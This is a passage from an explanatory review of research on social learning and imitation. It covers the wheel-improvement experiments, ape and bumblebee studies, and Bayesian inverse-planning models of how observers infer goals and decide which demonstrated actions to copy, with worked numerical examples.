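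These results suggest that seeing the actions matters more when it is harder to tell from the product how it was made. Nobody could tell from a loaf of manioc bread, for example, that the cook had grated the root before heating it. However, the planes, baskets and clay devices differed in many ways besides how easily people could infer the method from them. A better test would use one product and vary only how much of its construction people could see.

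### A wheel that became faster

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Boyd and their colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. All but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the wheel's speed with each.

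Two properties determine how fast the wheel goes. It gains speed more easily if the weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the front. Afterwards, the researchers tested each student's understanding by showing them ten pairs of wheels and asking which wheel in each pair would be faster.

In 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, with a possible maximum of about 154. Average test scores hardly changed, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten.

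Another 14 chains could also pass on written theories, but this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties. Those who inherited a theory about one property understood that property better than students without a theory, but understood the other less well. They mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to discover what it left out.

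The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues suspected that the test had missed some of what the students learned. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that the test included a third option, "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed that each option would be correct equally often might have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel in Lyon, wrote new tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their experiment, understanding increased as the wheels became faster.

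Osiurak thinks technical reasoning, an ability to reason largely without words about the physical properties of objects, explains much of how technology improves across generations. Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of improving technology concentrate on social abilities such as teaching and imitation and neglect technical ones. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak's group describes technical reasoning as a way of reconstructing a method, which leads different people towards the same good solution. If so, faithful transmission may depend less on copying than it appears to, because learners can fill in what they missed.

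*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version of the experiment, run with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again became faster. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to speed. However, written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to make faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was a poor measure of what people had learned, because it asked them to compare wheels after they had practised building them.

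Better theories may not have caused the higher speeds, though. Everyone after the first person in each chain had read the previous person's theory and seen previous arrangements, so theories and wheels could both have improved down the chain without either affecting the other.

Derex's students also had some understanding from the start. Guessing among three options would have given an average score of 3.3. Olivier Morin told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students had avoided arrangements that were bad for both acceleration and speed. The 2019 experiment therefore supports the claim that a technology can improve without its users coming to understand it better, but it does not show that people with no understanding could have improved the wheel.

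The students in the wheel experiment saw each result within about half a minute and could abandon a change that made the wheel slower, whereas the mother in Henrich's manioc example would have had to wait years for a result. The experiment also does not separate imitation from emulation, because the arrangement of the weights is visible in the finished wheel.

### Do apes copy or reinvent?

Researchers use diffusion chains to test whether animals can preserve a method over generations. They train one animal, let a second watch it, and then have the second demonstrate to a third. In Horner and colleagues' 2006 chains, chimpanzees preserved the technique the first animal had learned. Supporters of the copying account argue that if each chimpanzee had worked out the task alone, two equally good techniques should have become about equally common in every chain. *Imitation, emulation and the transmission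 of culture (commentary on S Hurley)* (2008) suggests from such experiments that poor copying may not be what holds back chimpanzee culture.

Claudio Tennie offers another explanation, that apes learn socially only what they could invent alone. He calls this range of behaviour a species' "zone of latent solutions". Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) propose in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* that ape cultures consist largely or entirely of such behaviour. On this view, diffusion chains are weak evidence of copying because chimpanzees often invent both techniques without a demonstration. Seeing one technique might only make a chimpanzee more likely to invent it.

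Captive apes have reinvented several behaviours found in the wild. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of "scooping", a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* describes chimpanzees that began using tools to scoop without having seen it done. However, an ape that could have invented a technique may still have learned it from others, just as people learn many things from one another that they could easily have worked out alone.

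Better evidence would come from a skill that apes can learn from others but cannot invent. Researchers left stones and nuts for a community of wild chimpanzees that did not crack nuts. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits in more than a year, and none learned to crack a nut, even though the researchers included some opened nuts. Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that complex wild techniques, such as extracting honey from underground nests, developed by successive additions. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that nobody observed that history, so researchers have to infer it.

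### Skills that individuals failed to invent

Two studies from 2024 tested such skills directly. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, chimpanzees had to fetch a wooden ball, pull open a spring-loaded drawer in a box, hold it open and put the ball inside. None of the 66 chimpanzees did this in three months, although about 75 balls lay around the box. The researchers left the box in place for another eight months and never found a ball in it.

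Fourteen chimpanzees later learned the skill from trained ones, in an order that depended on how often each had watched a success. From this, the researchers estimated that social transmission accounted for between 18.5% and 100% of the learning. But one chimpanzee saw 406 successes from close by and never managed the task.

Besides adding demonstrations in the second phase, the researchers attached the box to the mesh of the indoor quarters and had a person supply the food. These other changes might have made the chimpanzees more interested, although they do not easily explain why those that had watched more learned sooner. The study is good evidence that social learning extended what these chimpanzees could do, but weaker evidence that they imitated, since they may have learned only which objects to use and where.

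In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), bees could open a box and reach sugar solution only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and never opened one. Even the demonstrators learned to push the blue tab only after the researchers temporarily put a reward under it. Yet five of 15 observers learned both steps from a demonstrator without ever being rewarded for the first.

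The five observers that succeeded had all watched bees squeeze past both tabs in one continuous movement, while none of the five whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately succeeded. A split this uneven would occur about one time in 12 if the technique made no difference, so it could be chance. But Bridges and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Observers often followed a demonstrator so closely that they squeezed through the same gap, and the single movement brought the first step closer to the reward. A bee could therefore repeat the demonstrator's movements by following it and learn the sequence from the reward, without being able to imitate.

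So an animal may learn a skill it failed to invent without imitating anyone. The bee findings weaken the claim that only humans can learn such skills, but they do not show that chimpanzees copy techniques.

### When copying preserves error

When nobody can tell which steps of a method work, copying them all is safer than leaving some out, but it also preserves useless steps and mistakes. A community whose manioc processing removed the bitterness but left harmful amounts of cyanide would have little reason to suspect a problem. If learners preferred to copy healthier families, the mistake might gradually disappear, but only if some families processed manioc differently and were visibly healthier. As the University of Notre Dame essay points out, a process that favours survival need not favour more efficient methods or true beliefs.

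Henrich argues that a false belief can be useful. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated the shoulder blade of a caribou and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. If the cracks were effectively random, the ritual would have stopped the hunters from returning too often to places that caribou had learned to avoid. A hunter who realised that the cracks did not show where to find caribou might have gone back to a worse strategy. This explanation depends on the cracks being random and on caribou avoiding the places where they had met hunters.

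False beliefs can also discourage the exploration that would correct them. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) call such beliefs learning traps in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* The inherited theories about the wheel had a similar effect. In a second experiment, Derex's group gave people various theories about a physical system and rewarded them for improving the system. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* reports that inheriting a theory, whether accurate or not, made people consider fewer alternatives, both in the solutions they tried and in the theories they wrote.

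Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) give an example from engineering, where people understand a great deal about what they are making. Early turbine designers arbitrarily chose to attach each blade near the inner end of its airfoil. This choice let heat from the blades overheat the disc that held them, so engineers had to make the disc from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel. Copying can cause similar trouble when circumstances change and a step is no longer necessary. A community that tolerates a few people who do things differently is more likely to notice, provided that the results appear soon enough for others to compare them.

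## Mathematical models of inferring a goal from actions

A learner who emulates a goal has to infer it, often from only a few actions, whereas one who copies every step doesn't need to know what the steps are for. Mathematical models describe how a learner could infer the goal. They also address a weakness of the idea of rational imitation, which is that it can seem to fit any result. To build a model, the modeller must state which goals are possible and how much effort each action takes.

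The main approach is inverse planning, in which an observer infers a goal by asking which goals would make the observed actions a sensible plan. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used an early version to infer an agent's goal and predict its actions when its surroundings changed. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) relates the approach to inverse reinforcement learning, machine-learning methods that infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

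### How inverse planning works

An inverse planning model combines a planner, a prior and Bayes' rule. The planner gives the probability that someone with a particular goal would take each available action. To do so, it adds the cost of the action to the expected cost of reaching the goal from there. If C stands for this total, the softmax rule turns costs into probabilities:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × C(action)) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × C) over all available actions

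The rationality parameter, β, determines how reliably the person chooses the action that takes the least effort. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If β is 1, an action that takes two more units of effort than another is about 7.4 times less likely, and if β is 3, it is about 400 times less likely. Some papers divide by a noise parameter instead of multiplying by β, which is equivalent.

The prior is the probability of each goal before the observer sees any actions. Bayes' rule combines it with the planner's probabilities:

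P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means the observer then scales the results so they add up to 1. A detour is strong evidence against a goal if a direct route was open, because the planner gives the detour a low probability. If a wall blocked the direct route, the same detour is not evidence against the goal.

An observer who has inferred a goal can also run the planner forwards, with a different starting point or different obstacles, to predict what the other person will do next. If the observer adopts the goal and plans how to reach it with their own body and tools, the result is goal emulation.

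### Goals in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared such models with human judgments. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap the dot could pass through. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

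The researchers tested three inverse planning models with different priors. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a stop at a subgoal. They also tested a simple heuristic, that the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one to four complete paths and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting point. The table shows the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgments.

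| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best model. It failed mainly when the alien's latest movements suited goals A and B equally but its earlier path did not. For example, if the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The heuristic did not use the earlier path, so it rated the two goals about equally. People's judgments are good evidence that adults consider what someone could have done but didn't, as infants must also do to imitate rationally.

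However, no single prior gave the best predictions in all three experiments, and the best value of β was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Although some version of inverse planning fits each kind of judgment, the experiments therefore do not show that a single version fits all of them. Participants in the first two experiments also knew which goals were possible, which observers in everyday life often do not.

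### The naive utility calculus

Inverse planning can also estimate how much someone values a goal. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people assume from an early age that others choose goals and actions to maximise utility, the reward they expect minus the cost. An observer can then infer both quantities together:

P(costs, rewards | actions) ∝ P(actions | costs, rewards) × P(costs, rewards)

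The theory describes what people assume about one another, so it could be correct even if people often make choices that don't maximise their utility.

An observer can therefore learn more about rewards from actions that take more effort. If someone uses 5 units of effort to climb to a high shelf for an orange, the orange is probably worth more than 5 to them. If they use 1 unit to take one from the table, it might be worth 2 or 50. Refusals are more informative when the action is easy. Refusing an orange within reach suggests little interest in it, while refusing to climb for one could just mean that climbing is hard.

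Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues found that five-year-olds reason in this way. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The children inferred that it preferred crackers, although it had chosen each food once. In another, one puppet preferred crackers and a second liked both foods equally. Both puppets took cookies when the crackers were on a high box and the cookies were on a low one. When the experimenter asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

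A learner who copied the first puppet's latest choice would take cookies even with both foods within reach, whereas one who had inferred what the puppet wanted would know to give it crackers.

### Effort and value in infancy

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants also infer value from effort. In the first of three experiments, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For another target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Both targets then appeared at equal distances on level ground, and the character went to one of them. If the infants had inferred value from effort, they should have looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach.

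They did, for an average of 28.4 seconds compared with 21.8 when it chose the other target. A second experiment used ramps of different steepness to separate effort from distance and speed, and the averages were 30.9 and 27.1 seconds. A third used trenches, so that a harder jump was wider but no higher, and the averages were 23.1 and 17.5 seconds. The three experiments included 80 infants.

The character approached and refused each target equally often, so infants could not have inferred its preference just by counting approaches. But they might have compared only the two medium barriers, since it jumped the one in front of one target and refused the one in front of the other. Those barriers were equally costly, so comparing them requires attention to the barriers but not a trade-off between cost and reward. Liu and colleagues compared several computational models and found that only a model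 with abstract variables for both cost and reward accounted for all their results and those of several earlier infant studies.

Other studies support part of this account. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent chose the harder of two ways to reach the same goal, and 8.1 seconds when it chose the easier way. But infants may not apply the same reasoning to helping. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 12-month-olds did not seem to expect a helper to choose the action that saved someone else more effort.

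The infants in these experiments only watched, so the results don't show that infants consider effort and reward when deciding what to copy. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that infants do this in the head-touch experiment, inferring that an adult with free hands must find using her head rewarding, since using a hand would have been easier.

### A worked example: the head touch

Suppose an infant considers two goals that the adult might have, to turn the light on (prior probability 0.7) or to turn it on with her head (0.3). The cost of pressing the light is 3 with her head, 1 with a free hand and 6 with an occupied hand, and β is 1. An adult with the second goal always uses her head. These numbers are only illustrative.

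An adult who only wants the light on gets the same result whether she uses her head or her hands, so her choice depends only on the cost of each action. If her hands are free, the probability that she uses her head is e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻¹), or about 0.12. If they are occupied, it is e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.95.

After the adult presses the lamp with her head, Bayes' rule gives the probability that using her head was part of the goal:

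Hands free: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.78

Hands occupied: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31

The head press therefore raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.78 when the adult's hands are free but hardly changes it when they are occupied.

The probability depends strongly on both β and the prior. If β is 0, an adult who only wants the light on chooses at random, and the probability is 0.46 in both conditions. If β is 2, it is 0.96 with free hands and 0.30 with occupied hands. If the prior is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the probability after a head press with free hands is only 0.31. The model could represent the effect of pedagogical cues as a higher prior, because an adult who addresses the infant is more likely to be demonstrating a particular method.

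The number of presses might also matter. The adult in the original experiment pressed the lamp three times. If she made a new decision before each press, three presses with free hands would raise the probability from 0.78 to more than 0.99. If she decided once and repeated the action, the second and third presses would not change the probability. Modellers differ on this point. Baker and colleagues applied the softmax rule to each action, while Jara-Ettinger and colleagues applied it to whole plans.

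Predicting what the infant will do requires a further assumption, such as that the infant adopts the adult's goal and has the same costs. Under this assumption, the infant, whose hands are free, would use its head with probability 0.81 after seeing an adult with free hands and 0.39 after seeing one with occupied hands. The original result went in the same direction, but a closer match would mean little because the costs and priors are invented.

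The calculation shows that rational imitation is coherent, but it doesn't show that infants reason this way. It doesn't explain why infants who had grown used to the blanket copied the head touch as often as they did in Beisert and colleagues' experiment, or why many infants light the lamp by hand before using their heads.

### Physical and social costs

Modellers can estimate the effort an action takes from how bodies move, instead of setting it by hand. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called GenEA that plans which blocks to move, how the hands will move them and how the blocks will fall. It measures the effort of a plan by the kinetic energy of the movements. If a red block is holding up other blocks, for example, the plan that takes the least energy may be to pull it out and let the others fall into place.

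In one experiment, 60 people saw someone's first action on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person intended, or saw the final arrangement and judged which action had come first. The correlation between GenEA's predictions and these judgments was 0.88. Another 60 people judged whether someone had used one hand or two, and the correlation was 0.93. GenEA did better than simple geometric rules, ChatGPT 5.0 and a version of GenEA without physics. People also tended to answer faster when GenEA's evidence favoured one answer more strongly.

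Modelling the body also matters for the head touch, because an adult holding a blanket can't put her hands on the table for balance. If this raises the effort of her head press from 3 to 5 in the worked example, the probability that she wanted to use her head rises from 0.31 to 0.37. The extra effort would therefore make infants slightly more likely to copy her, not less. Paulus's explanation depends on infants matching the adult's posture, which inverse planning does not include.

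Actions can also have social costs. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added discomfort to physical effort:

cost = effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here "risk" is how much an action exposes two people to each other, "intimacy" is how close they are, and γ controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. Two people might bite from the same burrito because they are close, badly want it, or have no knife to cut it.

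Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, people weighed these explanations. They took sharing as stronger evidence that two people wanted the food if the two had a formal relationship. When they inferred the relationship instead, they took biting from the same burrito as weaker evidence of closeness if the two were very hungry or a knife was hard to get.

The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at about 0.99, but these correlations were calculated from averages over many scenarios, which hide differences between individual stories. The inverse planning model also relied on a language model to supply the alternative actions and score their features. Simpler versions without discomfort, or without reward and effort, could not reproduce the full pattern of judgments. Similar social discomfort might help explain why children copy useless steps in front of an adult, but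 these experiments did not test copying.

### Many goals fit the same actions

Baker and colleagues point out that an unlimited number of goals could explain any behaviour. More complex goals can always fit it more closely, because a modeller can add a subgoal for every turn in a path. Bayes' rule limits this if complex goals have lower priors, because a subgoal must then explain enough of the path to offset the lower prior. In their experiment on future paths, people inferred a subgoal more readily when an alien character made a large detour, and when it passed through the same point from several starting places.

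Seeing the same action again doesn't help an observer distinguish between two goals that lead to identical actions. In the head-touch example, the adult might use her head because she thinks it is the proper method or because she wants to amuse the infant. If each goal has a prior probability of 0.15, both probabilities rise to 0.39 after she presses with her head while her hands are free. The goals remain equally likely however many times she repeats the action. To tell them apart, the infant would need to see her in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions, such as when she thinks nobody is watching.

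A model's interpretation of useless steps also depends on which goals it includes. Suppose a woman taps the lid of a jar before opening it. If opening the jar is the only goal in the model, it will treat her taps as noise. If the model also includes the goal of performing a tapping-and-opening routine, it may infer that the taps matter. She may also believe that tapping loosens the lid, so the model may need to account for her beliefs about causes as well as her goals.

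Even when the outcome of an action is clear, an observer may not know whether the reward lies in the outcome or in the action itself. Someone who runs up a hill might enjoy running or might want to see the view. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that observers normally treat actions as costs and outcomes as rewards, and that they consider other explanations only when this one fails. An observer who does this will miss a goal such as enjoying the run unless something about the run looks odd.

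Most models also work with a short list of goals. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this restriction to known goals as a limit of both human mind-reading and inverse reinforcement learning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) loosens the restriction by representing goals as short computer programs, which can specify subgoals, the order of steps and constraints on movement. This allows many more goals but gives the observer more explanations to choose between.

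What an observer can infer also depends on which actions were available. Chen and colleagues note that sharing a burrito is weaker evidence about a relationship if the food truck has only one left. An observer who doesn't know that only one was left will infer too much from the sharing.

### Mistakes and false beliefs

The softmax rule treats mistakes only as occasional poor choices by someone who knows what every action would lead to, but people also fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a limited distance ahead, carries out that part of the plan and then plans again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds the possibility that the agent confuses one goal with a similar one or makes an unintended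 movement.

Alanqary and colleagues tested their model with a maze in which a character tried to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one sequence, the character used a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem and then had no key for the second. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the character would never reach it. The standard softmax model instead shifted towards a yellow gem, because that was the only one the character could still reach without a key.

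The new model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the judgments of 18 people across 16 sequences. The standard model did slightly better when the character took only a few wrong steps, but much worse when the character planned badly. In a second task, people recognised that a character stacking letters to spell "paer" was trying to spell "pear".

If the toddlers who completed the failed attempts in Meltzoff's experiment were inferring a goal, they must have allowed for the possibility that someone's actions would not achieve it. But the participants in the gem experiment were adults who knew the possible goals, so their judgments don't show how toddlers interpret a failure.

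False beliefs also make goals harder to infer. Baker and colleagues' maze models assumed that the alien knew the whole maze. If a woman opens an empty jar because she thinks it contains olives, a model with this assumption will treat her action as evidence that she didn't want an olive. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describe models that infer goals and beliefs together. In these models, a person's actions depend on what they believe, and their beliefs depend on what they have observed.

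Allowing for false beliefs adds ambiguity. The woman may want an olive and think the jar is full, or want an empty jar and know that it is empty. She would open it in either case. An observer needs further evidence to tell which is true, such as whether she could see inside the jar or looked disappointed afterwards.

### The cost of computation

Inverse planning can require far more computation than planning. Someone who wants a particular gem has to find one route, but an observer who doesn't know which gem they want may have to find the best route to each. If people can also have subgoals, false beliefs and limited foresight, the number of possible explanations becomes enormous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe computing the best plan for every goal in advance as "deeply intractable" in all but the simplest problems.

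Sequential Inverse Plan Search considers a limited number of guesses about a person's goal and current plan. It extends a plan only when the person does something the plan does not yet cover, and it drops guesses that fit the person's behaviour poorly. It can bring back a rejected goal if later actions make that goal more plausible. On many test problems, the method was accurate and often needed orders of magnitude less computation than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It can miss the right goal if that goal isn't among the possibilities it considers.

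People may avoid much of this inference by relying on habits and conventions. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) gives the example of a colleague in a hot office who asks someone to open a window. The listener can follow a familiar script for requests without working out what the colleague believes and wants, and needs to think harder only if the request is odd.

Shah and colleagues present their model as a description of the problem people solve, not the steps they take to solve it. Even a very close fit to human judgments therefore does not show whether people plan through each possible goal or use quicker methods that usually give the same answer. In the first maze experiment, using only the alien's latest movement worked almost as well as the best inverse planning model.

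## Mathematical models of which demonstrated actions to copy

A learner who already knows the goal still has to work out which demonstrated steps achieve it. Suppose a woman wipes her hands, turns the lid of a peanut butter jar and lifts it off. Someone who sees this once can't tell whether the wiping matters. After watching her make several sandwiches, they may notice that she always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes her hands. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) give this example in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, where they built a Bayesian model of this inference and tested it on preschoolers.

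### A toy that plays music

An experimenter showed a musical toy to 81 children aged three to five and said she didn't know how to make it go. She tried five sequences of three actions, such as squishing, pulling and shaking it. She named each action and performed each sequence twice. The researchers secretly controlled the music.

Each child saw one of three patterns of evidence. In the "ABC" pattern, the sequence ABC worked all three times the demonstrator tried it, but DEC and EDC failed. In the "BC" pattern, ABC, DBC and EBC all worked, but ADC and AEC failed. The "C" pattern had the same sequences as the "BC" pattern, but all of them worked. The child then had a turn, and the toy played as soon as they performed action C. The table shows how many children produced each sequence up to that point.

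| Pattern | A full sequence that had worked | Only BC | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC" | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "BC" | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| "C" | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Seven children in the "BC" pattern performed BC alone, which nobody had shown them. If children automatically treat every deliberate action as necessary, as Lyons, Young and Keil proposed, they should have copied full sequences in all three patterns. Confusion doesn't explain the short sequences either, because the "C" pattern contained the same actions and no child responded to it with BC. But most children in the "BC" pattern did not find the short solution. Ten copied a full sequence, and ten did something else, such as trying a new combination.

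### How the model works

The learner in the model considers each demonstrated sequence and each shorter version with the same ending, so after seeing ABC it also considers BC and C. A hypothesis is a set of up to five sequences, any of which would produce the music. The learner rejects any hypothesis that conflicts with a demonstration.

The prior combines two expectations, that an effect usually has few causes and that adults don't usually add pointless actions. The probability that a sequence of n actions is a cause is:

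P(cause) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × exp(−β × (n − 2)))

A low p means the learner expects few causes, and a β above 0 means the learner thinks longer sequences are more likely to be causes. The values p = 0.1 and β = 1.4 best fitted the children's behaviour. They give a prior probability of 0.31 for a three-action sequence, 0.10 for a two-action sequence and 0.03 for a single action.

In the "BC" pattern, C alone can't be a cause, because ADC ended in C and failed. Either BC is a cause, or ABC, DBC and EBC are three separate causes. Each three-action sequence has a higher prior probability (0.31) than BC (0.10), but the probability that all three are causes is only 0.31³, or about 0.03. The evidence therefore raises the probability that BC is a cause from 0.10 to 0.79.

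The model weights each hypothesis by its probability and assumes that the learner chooses at random among the causes in a hypothesis. Because a longer sequence might also be a cause, the probability that the learner performs BC alone is 0.49. Of the 17 children who performed either BC or a full sequence that had worked, seven (41%) chose BC. The same calculation for the "ABC" pattern gives 0.22, but only one of 21 children (5%) chose BC. Children who had seen a single successful sequence therefore copied it even more faithfully than the model predicts.

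The model's predictions correlated with the children's behaviour at 0.93 across the patterns. Buchsbaum and colleagues had fitted p and β to the same data, so the correlation is weaker evidence for the model than the same result on new data would be.

### A demonstrator who knows how the toy works

A second experiment tested the model more strictly because the researchers kept the same values. Another 27 children saw the "BC" pattern, but this time the experimenter said the toy was hers and she would show them how it worked. None performed BC alone, compared with seven in the first experiment. The number who copied a full sequence rose from 10 to 14, and the number who did something else rose from 10 to 13.

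The model predicted this shift, and its predictions correlated with the data at 0.99, though that figure is based on only a handful of proportions. The disappearance of the short solution is a reliable result, but the rise from 10 to 14 could easily be chance.

A teacher's demonstration differs from randomly collected data because the teacher chose it. According to *Learning from others*, most models of learning treat data as randomly collected facts about the world, so they can't explain why it matters who produced them. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) gives the example of a toy with two buttons and a light. If someone stumbles against both buttons and the light comes on, either button alone might have been enough. If the person presses both on purpose, both are more likely to be needed. And if the person is teaching a child how the toy works, the child can also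 ask why a helpful teacher would press an unnecessary button.

### A worked example: is the first step needed?

Suppose a demonstrator performs step A and then step B, and gets a reward. B is certainly needed. The learner's prior probability that A is needed is 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the probability after the demonstration:

P(A needed | A shown) = 0.3 × P(A shown | needed) ÷ (0.3 × P(A shown | needed) + 0.7 × P(A shown | useless))

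The result depends on how the learner thinks the demonstrator chooses steps.

| Demonstrator | Chance of showing A if needed | Chance of showing A if useless | Probability that A is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and includes A half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Wants the reward and picks any method that works | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Teaches, anticipating what the learner will infer | 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
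| Teaches, and rarely adds useless steps | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

The naive demonstrator's choice does not depend on whether A is needed, so seeing A leaves the probability that it is needed at 0.3. The last teacher always includes needed steps and adds a useless one a tenth of the time, so seeing A raises the probability to 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.81.

The third row is closer to how the published models represent teaching. The teacher tends to choose demonstrations that lead the learner to the right belief, and the learner interprets them with this in mind. Each calculation depends on the other, so the modeller repeats both until the numbers stop changing. In this example, if the teacher shows only methods that work, the numbers converge to 0.60.

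In a typical overimitation experiment, the adult behaves like a teacher but includes a useless step every time. A child who assumes that teachers rarely include useless steps can reasonably, but wrongly, infer that the step is necessary and copy it.

It can make sense for the child to include step A even if the child thinks it is probably unnecessary. If A takes one unit of effort and leaving out a needed step loses a reward worth V units, the child does better on average by including A whenever the probability that it is needed, multiplied by V, is more than 1. At a probability of 0.3, the reward has to be worth more than about 3.3 units. As with shortening a traditional method, this changes if the child can see a failure and easily try again.

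Trusting a teacher also affects what a learner infers from what the teacher leaves out. If a toy had other functions, a good teacher would presumably have shown them. Gelpi and Buchsbaum describe a 2011 study by Bonawitz and colleagues in which children explored a toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions if an adult had taught them one.

### Toddlers, preschoolers and capuchins

If children copy useless steps because they infer that someone is teaching them, learners who don't make that inference should copy less. Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, tested 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months with a box that dispensed stickers. The demonstrator performed two actions, such as spinning a dial and pulling a lever, but only the second was needed to get a sticker. The demonstrator performed the first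 action sometimes on the same box and sometimes on a separate one.

Some toddlers saw a demonstrator who seemed to be reading a clipboard and never noticed the sticker. Others saw one who watched the box and picked up the sticker but ignored them. The rest saw one who made eye contact with them, called them by name and said "look!"

The toddlers performed the first action before activating the box only 12% of the time. They did so more often when that action was on the same box, but the demonstrator's behaviour made no significant difference. In an earlier session, 37 of the 42 toddlers had copied a single action on their first attempt, so they were able to learn from a demonstration.

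Tecwyn and colleagues conclude that toddlers notice eye contact and speech but don't infer from them that someone is teaching. The modelling only weakly supports this conclusion. In the best-fitting model, toddlers distinguished deliberate actions from unknowing ones but not from teaching, but a model in which they also recognised teaching fitted almost as well.

The best-fitting model also gave toddlers a prior probability of 0.93 that a single action was enough, which corresponds to a prior of 0.07 that A is needed in the worked example. That probability rises to 0.13 if the demonstrator simply wants the reward, and to 0.14 if the demonstrator is a teacher who anticipates the learner's inference. Toddlers could therefore understand teaching and still behave almost the same in both cases. They would copy a teacher noticeably more only if they expected teachers to add useless steps very rarely.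 At the table's rate of 0.1, the probability that A is needed would rise to 0.43.

Preschoolers, by contrast, performed both actions on 67% of activations in the same task. After a teaching demonstration, they copied even when the first action was on a separate box, but were less likely to do so if the demonstrator had ignored them. These results are from a project that appeared as a preprint five years later.

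The preprint *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* (Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, 2025) compared 39 children aged three to five with 21 capuchin monkeys. Both species learned from the demonstrations, and both responded to the demonstrator's communicative cues and to whether the first action could plausibly cause the reward. The researchers compared each species' behaviour with models that made different social and physical assumptions, and concluded that children may be unique in treating communicative cues as a sign of teaching.

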